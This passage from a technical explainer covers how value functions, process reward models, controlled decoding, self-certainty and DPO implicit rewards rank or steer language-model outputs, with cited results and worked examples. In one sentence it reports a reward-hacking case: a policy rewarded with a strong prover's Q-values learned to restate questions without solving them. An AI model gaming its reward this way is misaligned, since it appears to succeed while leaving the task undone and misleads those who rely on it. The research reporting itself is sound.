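The program's score is the sum of r̃ over all its tokens. Because γ is close to 1, the intermediate values nearly cancel, leaving the value of the prompt plus the sum of the advantages. The score therefore ranks programs for the same prompt approximately by their total advantage. With perfect estimates, the score would equal the true reward, which ranged from −1 for a program that didn't compile to 1 for one that passed every test. The actual scores were spread over tens of points, so they are useful for ranking but not as estimates of the reward.

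B-Coder's ranking still helped on problems and programs outside its training. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the top-ranked of 512 programs was correct for 20.1% of problems, compared with 13.5% for an unranked program. On the harder APPS benchmark, using B-Coder to rank 256 programs per problem from another model, CodeRL, raised CodeRL's success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%.

Some later work moved away from bootstrapping, which means training a network on its own predictions. Yuan and colleagues prefer λ = 1 for the critic partly because bootstrapped targets tend to be unstable, and Q♯, described below, does not use them.

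### Learning the order of steps

The Process Q-value Model (PQM) learns to rank steps by Q-value, without a numerical target for any step. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-value Rankings*, derive the ranking by assuming that an ideal policy usually follows a correct step with another correct step, and succeeds more often from a correct prefix than from a wrong one. Suppose the ideal policy's next step is correct 90% of the time, and the policy then succeeds with probability 0.95 after a correct step and 0.10 after a wrong one. Its value before the step is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865, and a correct step raises it to 0.95. Q-values therefore increase along a series of correct steps. By the same reasoning, they decrease along a series of wrong steps, and the first wrong step should cause a large drop.

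The loss turns this order into a competition. For the t-th correct step, with Q-value Q_t, it is

L = −ln [e^(Q_t) / (sum of e^Q over the prompt and correct steps up to t + sum of e^(Q + ζ) over wrong steps)]

The prompt has a fixed Q of 0, and ζ is a margin added to the scores of wrong steps. Suppose two correct steps have scores of 1 and 2 and a wrong step has −1. Without a margin, the second correct step has a 64% share and a loss of 0.44. With ζ = 4, its share falls to 24% and its loss rises to 1.44, so training pushes the wrong step's score much further down. The final loss is the average of these losses over the correct steps.

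Li and Li left out the order among wrong steps because their training data marked every step after the first error as wrong, whether or not it was. Including that order generally lowered accuracy. More fundamentally, the theory assumes an ideal policy, but the data came from Math-Shepherd, which counts a step as correct if an ordinary model can reach the right answer from it within a few attempts.

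PQM still chose better solutions than a network trained with cross-entropy to classify each step. Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, and the selector returned the one whose lowest step score was highest. Accuracy was 51.4% with PQM, 39.8% with the step classifier and 43.2% with an outcome reward model, compared with 37.4% for a single solution. PQM's improvement over the step classifier was smaller for two weaker models, at 2.6 and 2.0 percentage points.

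In one solution in the paper, the fourth step incorrectly subtracts 11 from both sides of an equation. At that step, the classifier's score fell from 0.85 to 0.63, while PQM's score, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.004. The drop in PQM's score showed the error more clearly, but PQM's scores are hard to compare between problems because every prompt starts at 0, regardless of difficulty.

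### Values for steered generation

Developers can also use a value function to steer a language model without changing its weights. Mudgal and colleagues call this controlled decoding. For each token, they look for the distribution that best balances a higher expected value against a low KL divergence from a frozen reference model. The solution multiplies each token's original probability by an exponential of its value:

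π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × e^(λV(s, a))

Here V(s, a) is the value of the text after token a is added, and λ sets how strong the steering is. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% and lead to values of 0.2 and 0.7. With λ = 5, their new probabilities are 42% and 58%.

Mudgal and colleagues trained V in two ways. CD-FUDGE copies the final reward to every prefix, as OVM does. CD-Q uses a Bellman backup. Its target is the average of the network's values over all possible next tokens, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. Both methods estimate the expected reward if the frozen reference model finishes the text. CD-Q can learn from responses written by other models, and in a test that used response length as the reward, its predictions were much less noisy than CD-FUDGE's.

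Mudgal and colleagues trained both versions on the scores of a reward model, but neither judged finished responses as accurately as that model did. The reward model identified the preferred response in 70.9% of test pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 62.9% and 63.1% for the value functions. Training therefore lost some of the information in the reward model's scores. Without retraining, CD-Q still steered other models in the PaLM 2 family about as well as best-of-N, even though it had learned to predict rewards for a different model's continuations.

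Controlled decoding treats each token as if the unsteered reference model will write everything after it. In fact, the steered model will write the rest, and it may find good continuations that the reference model rarely takes. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, use the value of the best policy for the whole response, counting both its reward and the KL penalty for all later tokens. When the reward comes only at the end, this value is

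V*(s) = η ln E[e^(R/η)]

E is the average over the reference model's completions, and η is the weight of the KL penalty. The formula comes from a Bellman equation in which e^(V*/η) at one position is the average of e^(V*/η) at the next. Adding a token produces exactly one new text, so the equation can be applied at every later token until only the final reward remains. The reference model's completions are therefore enough to estimate the value of a better policy, without bootstrapping.

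An example from the paper shows how the choice of future policy can reverse a ranking. The left branch always earns a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the reference model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The table applies the assumptions behind several methods to these branches, ignoring discounting and estimation errors:

| Who finishes the text | Method | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
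| Reference model, sampling normally | OVM, controlled decoding | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Reference model, always taking the likeliest action | B-Coder | 0.10 | 0 |
| Best policy supported by the data | ILQL as τ approaches 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Best policy with a KL penalty, η = 0.1 | Q♯ | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The left branch is better under the first two assumptions, and the right branch is better under the last two. A PPO critic's estimates would start close to the first row and change as the policy learned to take the better path.

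The reversal requires rewards other than 0 and 1. If every answer is either right or wrong and the reference model succeeds with probability p, then V* = η ln [1 + p(e^(1/η) − 1)]. This rises with p, which is the ordinary value, so choosing the highest-valued candidate gives the same result with either one. The two still differ when used to adjust token probabilities, because the adjustments depend on how far apart the candidates' values are.

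To train Q♯, Zhou, Wang and colleagues had the steered model begin each response and the reference model finish it from a random point. A network learned to predict the distribution of rewards, using cross-entropy for right-or-wrong answers. They then repeated the process with the improved network, so the training data included prefixes that steering would produce. Because the network predicts the reward distribution rather than V*, developers can change η without retraining it.

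A 1-billion-parameter Q♯ scorer raised the GSM8K accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 69.1% to 78.4%, compared with 77.8% for controlled decoding. On MATH, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.9% to 46.7%, compared with 45.3% for controlled decoding. The methods differed more in their KL divergence from the original model, which for Q♯ was less than half that of controlled decoding in all four combinations of model and benchmark.

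Zhou, Wang and colleagues also used Q♯ to choose among eight finished solutions from the unsteered models, taking the Q-value of the end token as the score:

| Selection method | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | MATH, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 69.1% | 43.9% |
| Majority vote | 85.8% | 57.0% |
| Highest Q♯ score | 85.9% | 54.0% |
| Vote weighted by Q♯ scores | 88.5% | 59.2% |

### Q and advantage across prefixes

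Ranking siblings by Q or by advantage gives the same order, even when the estimate of V is wrong, because calculating the advantage subtracts the same number from each Q-value. Errors in Q can still put siblings in the wrong order.

A beam search also compares steps that follow different prefixes, and there the two scores can disagree:

| | Value before the step | Q of the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
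| Step from prefix 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| Step from prefix 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |

Q is higher for the first step, and the advantage is higher for the second. If the policy will finish one of these texts without further search, Q is the right score to use, because the first text has an 82% chance of success and the second only 50%. The advantage measures how much the latest step helped, regardless of how promising the text already was. It can still be useful in a search with many more choices to make, because a search guided only by Q may fill its beam with continuations of one strong prefix and drop a weaker prefix that has just improved.

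### Measuring progress under another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, combine the two scores. Their process advantage verifier (PAV) predicts the advantage of a step under a second policy, called the prover. The search ranks steps by

Q^π(s, a) + α × A^μ(s, a)

Here π is the base policy that writes the solutions, μ is the prover and α is the weight given to progress. The first term of the combined score is calculated with the base policy finishing the text, and the second with the prover finishing it. If the table's advantages came from the prover, the first step would score higher with α = 1 (0.84 to 0.70), and the second step would score higher with α = 2 (0.90 to 0.86).

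The prover's chance of success needs to differ between good steps and bad ones. A very weak model fails after almost any step, and a very strong one succeeds after almost any step, so the advantages under either model are close to zero. Setlur and colleagues often used a best-of-K version of the base policy as the prover. If the base policy succeeds with probability q and a perfect checker selects among K attempts, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose a step raises q from 0.2 to 0.3. The advantage is 0.10 under the base policy, 0.17 with K = 4 and less than 0.001 with K = 32.

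Setlur and colleagues sampled solutions from the prover, then sampled completions from each prefix of those solutions. They trained the verifier with a cross-entropy loss to predict the share of each prefix's completions that succeeded. This share is a less noisy label than the single outcome OVM uses. With a small sampling budget, it was better to sample more solutions, and with a larger one, it was better to sample more completions per prefix.

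Experiments on MATH used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Beam search with the combined score was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient. With the 9-billion-parameter model, it was also eight times more compute-efficient than beam search with Q alone. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of measuring progress from the benefit of consulting a second policy. The search used the combined score only for intermediate steps and chose the final solution with Q^π.

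The choice of prover mattered as predicted. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the larger model itself.

Setlur and colleagues also used the combined score as a reward in reinforcement learning. Accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same level. The advantages had to come from a separate prover, because adding the base policy's own advantages gives the same update as using outcome rewards alone. Rewarding a strong prover's Q-values worked less well because the policy learned to restate the question without solving it. A strong prover could still succeed after a restatement, so restatements had high Q-values. VAPO and the repaired PPO of 2025 also train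 on advantages, but they measure them under the policy being trained, without a separate prover.

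## Can a model's own probabilities choose its best response?

The value functions described so far all need their own training, but a policy's token probabilities are available as soon as it has written a response. The simplest score computed from them is the response's likelihood. Self-certainty also uses the probabilities of tokens the model could have written but didn't. The implicit reward compares a response's probability before and after preference training, and in theory it measures an advantage.

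### Likelihood and length

Likelihood selection returns the candidate with the highest log-probability, ln π(y | x), which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its m tokens. The sum favours short responses. Dividing it by m gives the average per token and removes this direct penalty on length. Many papers report perplexity, which is e raised to minus this average, so choosing the lowest perplexity is the same as choosing the highest average.

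In the invented example of three maths solutions, the log-probabilities were −48 for A (correct), −60 for B (wrong but polished) and −20 for C (wrong, short and common). Suppose the solutions have 120, 200 and 40 tokens. The average log-probabilities per token are −0.40, −0.30 and −0.50. C has the highest total and B has the highest average, so length normalisation changes the choice from C to B, which is also wrong.

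Normalisation also does not reliably make likelihood a better sign of correctness. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had five models with up to 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions by scoring each option, then measured how often a correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 50% is chance. The summed score did better than the average in eight of ten combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the summed score reached 75% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, compared with 56% for the average. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the figures were 74% and 59%. Because the study compared short answers to different questions, it is only indirect evidence about choosing among long responses to one prompt.

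Phalod also asked each model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "True" as the score. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this reached 89% on ARC-Challenge but only 67% on TruthfulQA. A model that has learned a misconception may well give "True" a high probability when asked to check it.

*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested average log-probability on long responses. Llama 3.1 8B wrote up to 64 solutions to each problem in LiveBench-Math. Choosing the solution with the highest average improved accuracy when there were few solutions, but accuracy stopped improving or fell beyond 16. The average also favoured longer solutions, whereas the summed score favours shorter ones. On MATH problems, it gave high scores to many responses that never reached an answer, often because they repeated themselves. Repeated text is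 easy to predict, so each new token has a high probability and raises the average.

### Self-certainty

Self-certainty measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform. If the vocabulary has W tokens, the score is

self-certainty = −(1 / mW) × Σₜ Σⱼ ln [W × p(j | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

The outer sum runs over the m positions in the response and the inner sum over every token j in the vocabulary. At each position, the inner sum divided by −W is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's distribution. This divergence is zero when all tokens are equally likely.

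The token the model wrote contributes only one of the W terms. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The self-certainty at this position is 2.08. If the probabilities are instead 0.97, 0.028, 0.001 and 0.001, the self-certainty rises to 2.97, although the most likely token is no more probable. With a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, the score depends mainly on how close to zero the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are.

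Self-certainty was the only measure tested that kept improving as N rose to 32 and 64, and it had little relation to response length. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B with several ways of choosing a response. In CRUXEval, the model has to give the output of short programs. "First answer" means the first response that contains a readable answer.

| Benchmark | N | First answer | Highest self-certainty | Majority vote | Ranked vote |
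|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 32 | 17.7% | 22.0% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
| GSM8K | 64 | 82.1% | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| MATH | 64 | 49.1% | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| CRUXEval | 64 | 42.9% | 45.8% | 50.4% | 50.9% |

Self-certainty beat a single answer on every benchmark but lost to a majority vote on all of them. The ranked vote combines self-certainty with majority voting. Kang and colleagues sort the N responses by self-certainty and give the response at rank r a vote with weight (N − r + 1)^p. With N = 4 and p = 1, the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The table uses p = 1.2. With p = 2, accuracy on MATH fell to 60.0%, below the majority vote.

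Ranks also avoid a problem with the raw scores. Adding up the self-certainty of matching answers gave 63.5% on MATH, almost the same as a plain vote, probably because the scores are similar in size. Averaging self-certainty within each group of matching answers gave only 32.9%. An answer that appears once can have a very high average by luck, while a common answer's average stays close to the overall average.

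Self-certainty has a clearer use in program writing, where voting doesn't help because responses rarely match. On LiveCodeBench, choosing responses by self-certainty beat always taking the most probable next token, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The experiments did not include a reward model, so they don't show how much accuracy a developer loses by not training one.

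### The implicit reward

Likelihood and self-certainty work with any language model. The implicit reward needs a policy trained on preferences, usually by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO starts from a common training goal, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. As in controlled decoding, the solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential, here of the reward:

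π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy:

β ln [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = R(x, y) − β ln Z(x)

The left side is the implicit reward. Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. DPO therefore puts the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of a reward model's score:

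L = −ln σ(β ln [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β ln [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

Training on this loss changes the policy's probabilities directly, without a separate reward network.

Suppose the reference model gave the three maths solutions log-probabilities of −52, −61 and −19. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × (−48 + 52) = 0.4 for A, 0.1 for B and −0.1 for C. Solution C is still by far the most probable, but training made A more probable and C less so. Picking the solution with the highest implicit reward gives A, which is correct, but only because we assumed in this example that training moved the probabilities in the right direction.

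As with a scalar reward model, only the differences between candidates' implicit rewards are useful, so a negative implicit reward doesn't mean that a response is bad. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the average implicit reward of the reference model's own tokens is −β times a KL divergence. This average starts at zero and must fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO, and even those responses then tend to lose probability during DPO.

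### Why the log ratio is an advantage

The same reasoning applies to each token. Let Q(s, a) be the expected final reward, minus future KL penalties, if token a comes next and the best policy then continues. At state s, that policy maximises

Σₐ π(a | s) × (Q(s, a) − β ln [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)])

The solution is

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β), where V(s) = β ln Σₐ π_ref(a | s) e^(Q(s, a)/β)

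Taking logarithms gives

β ln [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The right side is called the soft advantage because V is a smoothed maximum of the Q-values instead of their ordinary average. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, their Q-values are 0.8 and 0.6, and β = 0.1. V is then 0.743, so the advantages are +0.057 and −0.143. The best policy gives the tokens probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119. For the first token, 0.1 × ln(0.881/0.5) is 0.057, which matches its advantage.

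Adding up the log ratios cancels the intermediate values, as with ordinary advantages. The total for a partial response is the value of the text so far minus the value of the prompt. For a finished response, it is R(x, y) − V(x), which matches the response-level formula because V(x) = β ln Z(x). One token's log ratio therefore compares alternative next tokens after the same text, while the total can compare partial responses that began differently.

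This gives policies a theoretical advantage over scalar reward models. Rashid and colleagues proved that a scalar reward model can fit full responses perfectly while giving arbitrary scores to partial ones. A policy can't do this, because the probability of a prefix is the sum of the probabilities of all its completions. A policy with the right probability for every full response therefore has the right value for every prefix. Real preference data covers only a tiny share of possible responses, so this condition is far from met in practice.

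Rafailov and colleagues also prove that any language model is optimal for some reward function, even a model that was never trained on preferences. The identity alone is therefore no evidence of quality. Preference training is needed to make the log ratios match a reward that someone wants.

There is some evidence that DPO's implicit rewards can locate errors within a response. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In one example, they changed a correct summary so that a salary offer of 38k became 250k and an entry-level job became a management position. The token-level implicit rewards identified both errors and changed little elsewhere, although the training labels had only compared whole summaries. This example illustrates the method but doesn't measure how often it finds errors.

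They also used the DPO policy's plain likelihood to guide a beam search. In theory, this likelihood mixes quality with typicality:

β ln π*(y | x) = R(x, y) + β ln π_ref(y | x) − V(x)

Keeping five beams instead of one raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, a sign of overoptimisation.

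### Training the prefix ratios directly

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, prove the prefix result separately and build a training method on it. The value they recover is the one that Q♯ estimates with a separate network, up to scale and an added constant. Their method samples a group of K responses from the previous version of the policy and cuts them all at the same random position. For each prefix i, it computes the probability ratio qᵢ between the current policy and the previous one. The loss is

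L = −Σᵢ wᵢ ln [qᵢ / Σⱼ qⱼ], where wᵢ = e^(Rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ e^(Rⱼ/β)

Suppose β = 0.5 and one of three responses gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The successful response's prefix then gets a weight of about 79%, and the other two prefixes get about 11% each. Training moves the ratios towards these proportions. Dividing by the group's total cancels the unknown constant, so the method needs no critic.

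Training on prefixes worked better than training on complete responses alone in most of the comparisons. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model acting as a helpful assistant, the average reward was 3.37 with prefixes, 2.56 with complete responses only and 2.01 with GRPO. On summarisation, where responses are short, the average was 3.35 with prefixes and 3.40 with complete responses only. On AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 42.5% after training on prefixes and 35.0% after GRPO. Choi and colleagues measured the trained policies and did not use the ratios to choose among responses, so the results support the training method more than the selector.

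### Implicit and explicit rewards from the same data

In theory, the implicit reward and a scalar reward model can represent the same preferences. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested whether the two learn preferences equally well. They trained both on each of three preference datasets, starting from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, and measured pairwise accuracy. On new examples from the training dataset, the scalar model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%, with an average lead of about three percentage points and a maximum of seven.

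There were exceptions. A Gemma 2B policy trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena was 73.6% accurate on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a collection of reward-model tests, while its scalar counterpart was 62.0% accurate. With UltraFeedback as the training data, the policy was 71.7% accurate and the scalar model 83.0%.

The gap also mattered when the scores were used to choose among responses. Lin and colleagues had a policy write eight responses to each new prompt, used either the scalar model or the implicit reward to pick the best and the worst, and trained the policy on the resulting pairs. After two rounds, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the scalar model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

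In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by comparing explicit (scalar) reward models with implicit ones. Both kinds shared the same initial language model, training data and Bradley-Terry loss, and differed only in how they computed the score.

In a small controlled test, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses that expressed agreement and four rejected ones that expressed disagreement, then trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on them. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly, even for new prompts. On paraphrases of those responses, explicit accuracy stayed at 1.0 and implicit accuracy fell to about 0.02. Guessing would have given 0.5, so the implicit models almost always ranked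 paraphrased disagreement above paraphrased agreement. Training on only eight response texts makes it unusually easy for a model to rely on exact wording, and the effect was smaller with realistic data.

The realistic tests used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on either UltraFeedback, which contains general chat, or RewardMATH. The table gives average accuracy. "New wording" means paraphrased or translated responses for the chat-trained models, and a different set of maths responses for the maths-trained models.

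| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | New domain (maths and code) | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | New domain (chat and code) | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models were better whenever the wording changed. When the domain changed, implicit models were about ten points better after chat training and roughly equal after maths training, where both were close to guessing. Razin and colleagues do not establish why the implicit models did better after chat training. This advantage is also less certain than the implicit models' weakness on new wording, because it conflicts with Lin and colleagues' result for a Gemma 2B model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on reasoning.

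### Learning to verify without learning to generate

One proposed explanation is that an implicit reward model must learn a harder task. Raising a response's implicit reward raises its probability, so it would seem that the model must learn to write correct responses as well as recognise them.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to verify responses without learning to generate correct ones. It can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that factor is 148. If the reference model generates a correct response once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy could be a perfect verifier and still need almost seven billion attempts to generate one.

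Researchers tested whether an implicit reward model must learn to generate what it verifies. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs of routes, one valid and one invalid. On new networks, the implicit model was 99.3% accurate and the explicit model 98.0%. The implicit model's policy did not generate a single valid cycle, even for the networks in its training data, so the model had learned to verify cycles without learning to generate them.

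### How training on one response affects its paraphrases

The explanation that survived concerns what a training step does to responses outside the training data. To isolate it, Razin and colleagues hold the network's hidden states h fixed and train only the output layer. After one step on a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the explicit score of another response y′ changes in proportion to

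h(y′) · [h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)]

The score rises if the hidden state of y′ is more like that of the preferred response, y⁺. Hidden states partly represent meaning, so a paraphrase of y⁺ should score higher even if the two share no tokens.

The implicit reward changes by a sum over pairs of tokens, one from y′ and one from a training response. Each pair contributes the similarity of the hidden states just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient. For token a in y′ and token b in the training response, the coefficient is

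ρ = 1(a = b) − π(a | b's context) − π(b | a's context) + overlap

The overlap is the product of each token's probabilities in the two contexts, summed over the vocabulary. Pairs with y⁺ add to the change and pairs with y⁻ subtract from it. The coefficient is always positive for identical tokens, but it tends to be negative for different tokens when each is a likely alternative to the other, as often happens between paraphrases.

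A one-word example makes this concrete. Suppose a model can answer a prompt with one of four tokens, and training prefers "Yes" to "No":

| Token | Probability | ρ with "Yes" | ρ with "No" | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| No | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 | −1.1 |
| Sure | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Nope | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The changes leave out factors shared by every token. "Yes" gains and "No" loses, but "Sure" and "Nope" fall by the same amount, so the model has learned nothing about which is better. Razin and colleagues prove this for one-token responses in general. With fixed hidden states, an implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% however long it trains, while an explicit model can rank the tokens correctly if their hidden states are well separated.

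The implicit model's accuracy can fall below 50% on longer responses. Negative coefficients can lower the scores of a preferred response's paraphrases and raise the scores of a rejected response's paraphrases, which fits the accuracy of 0.02. The proof assumes fixed hidden states, but the weakness also appeared in experiments that trained the whole network. Razin and colleagues also tested whether two other differences between the models explained the gap. It remained when they trained the explicit head on the hidden states of every token and when they dropped the reference model from the implicit reward. A model that was asked whether each response was good, and scored it by the probability of answering "Yes", behaved like an explicit model.

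### DPO models on *RMGAP*

Zhou and Li also tested DPO models on *RMGAP*, their benchmark of user-specific preferences, with the log ratio as the score. The table compares one of them with other models. Guessing would give 25% on best-of-4:

| Model | Score | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | Implicit reward | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Tulu 3 8B RM | Scalar reward | 62.7% | 39.3% |
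| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Scalar reward | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Discounted likelihood | 61.3% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Probability of "YES" | 66.8% | 43.8% |

The two Tulu models share a backbone, and the scalar version scored about eight points higher on best-of-4. But the models in the benchmark differ in training data, so this gap can't be attributed to the type of score alone, unlike the gap in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

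Discounted likelihood beat the DPO model, even though it uses no reward head or reference model. It gives each token's log-probability 0.93 times the weight of the previous token's, so the first 32 tokens carry about 90% of the weight in responses that average several hundred tokens. The opening of a response may reveal enough about its style to match it to the request. Other models wrote the candidates, so in this test the likelihood measures how well a response fits the prompt rather than how typical it is of the model that wrote it.

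## Which scores choose best when tested on the same model?

The models on *RMGAP* differ in their training data as well as in the kind of score they produce. In a fairer test, two selectors would choose among responses from the same policy, and ideally both would be trained on the same data. Few experiments have compared value functions and reward models this way, and none has controlled for every difference. So far, value functions have worked better than reward models on unfinished text, but results on finished responses are mixed. In one experiment, a PPO critic did no better than random choice, while in another, a value model trained on millions of completions beat a reward model.

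### Tree search with a PPO critic

The oldest of these experiments, from 2023, used GPT-2 Large, a tiny model by current standards. Liu and colleagues trained it with PPO to continue negative openings in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier supplied the reward, and PPO trained a critic alongside the policy as usual. Liu and colleagues then tried both the classifier and the critic as selectors, first among finished continuations and then inside a tree search.

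The search is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which the AlphaGo programs used to play Go. To choose one token, the program builds a tree whose root is the text written so far. Each branch adds a token and leads to a longer text. For each text s the program records the number of visits, N(s), and the average value found there and further down the tree, V̄(s). It also keeps a Q-value for each branch. It then repeats four stages, 50 times in this experiment:

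1. Selection: starting from the root, the program follows the branch with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c × π(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s′)) until it reaches a text that it has not explored. Here s′ is the text after token a, and c sets how much the program explores.
2. Expansion: it adds a branch for each of the policy's 50 most probable next tokens.
3. Evaluation: the critic scores the new text as it stands, without a rollout to the end.
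4. Backup: the program carries this score back towards the root. It sets each Q(s, a) on the path to the token's own reward plus V̄(s′), and each V̄(s) to the average of the Q-values below it, weighted by visits.

After the last repetition, the program draws a token at random, favouring the branches with the most visits. It then starts again for the next token.

In one example, the prompt was "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one". The policy's most probable next token was "bad", which led to a negative continuation, but the search chose "person". Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the program has visited the root 16 times, including 12 visits that went on to "bad" and 3 that went on to "person". The policy gives "bad" a probability of 0.6 and "person" 0.1, but their Q-values so far are 0.2 and 0.7. With c = 1, the selection scores are

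"bad": 0.2 + 0.6 × 4/13 = 0.38

"person": 0.7 + 0.1 × 4/4 = 0.80

The next visit therefore goes to "person". The second term shrinks as a branch gets more visits, so a token keeps the highest score only if its Q-value stays high.

Liu and colleagues started each new branch's Q-value at its parent's value, rather than at the standard zero. A PPO critic's values can run into the tens, so if branches start at zero, the first one explored could look far better than all the others. The search produced a positive continuation 86.7% of the time with this change and at most 79.7% without it.

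The table gives the main results. Perplexity comes from a larger GPT-2 model, and a lower figure indicates more fluent text.

| How the program chose | Score | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling from the policy | None | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best of 50 continuations | Critic | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Best of 50 continuations | Reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| Token by token, without a tree | Critic | 62.5% | 4.94 |
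| Tree search | Reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| Tree search | Critic | 86.7% | 3.42 |

The reward model was much better than the critic at choosing among finished continuations, but the critic was better at guiding the search. The critic's advantage in search makes sense because it had learned to score unfinished text written by this policy, while the reward model was a classifier that predated the policy and had no special training on partial sentences. The tree search also helped, since using the critic to choose each token without looking ahead gave only 62.5% and much less fluent text.

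The critic's failure on finished text is more surprising, since an ideal value function and an ideal reward model would agree there. A possible cause is that PPO doesn't train the critic to match the reward of the finished text, as Liu and colleagues mention in an appendix. The critic never trains on text that includes the final token, so its score for the complete continuation is an extrapolation. This explanation is an inference from how PPO works, and the experiment didn't test it. The search also used the critic to score finished texts, but most of the values in its tree came from unfinished texts, which the critic had been trained to score.

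The reward model in this experiment was also the objective, so its score could not rise while the true reward fell. The test therefore can't show whether either selector would suffer from overoptimisation. For the same reason, 72.2% is probably close to the best any selector could have done with the 50 finished continuations. If the classifier that supplied the reward also graded the results, best-of-50 could fail only when all 50 continuations were negative. The tree search could exceed this limit because it generated continuations that were not in the sample.

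Human raters also preferred the search's sentiment, choosing its continuation 49% of the time and the plain policy's 27%. But they found the plain policy's text more relevant to the prompt, by 44% to 37%. For negative continuations, that gap grew to 50% against 30%. The table doesn't show this loss of relevance because the classifier measured only sentiment. When the policy was trained for longer instead, with nine times as many additional PPO steps, plain sampling reached 86.3%, but perplexity rose to 4.12.

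The critic was similarly weak at choosing among finished texts in two other tasks. When the goal was a negative continuation, plain sampling succeeded 65.3% of the time, best-of-50 with the critic 65.6%, and tree search with the critic 91.1%. In a test of toxic language, the highest toxicity among 25 continuations averaged 0.188 with plain sampling. Choosing the best of 20 with the critic lowered it to 0.178, and tree search lowered it to 0.124.

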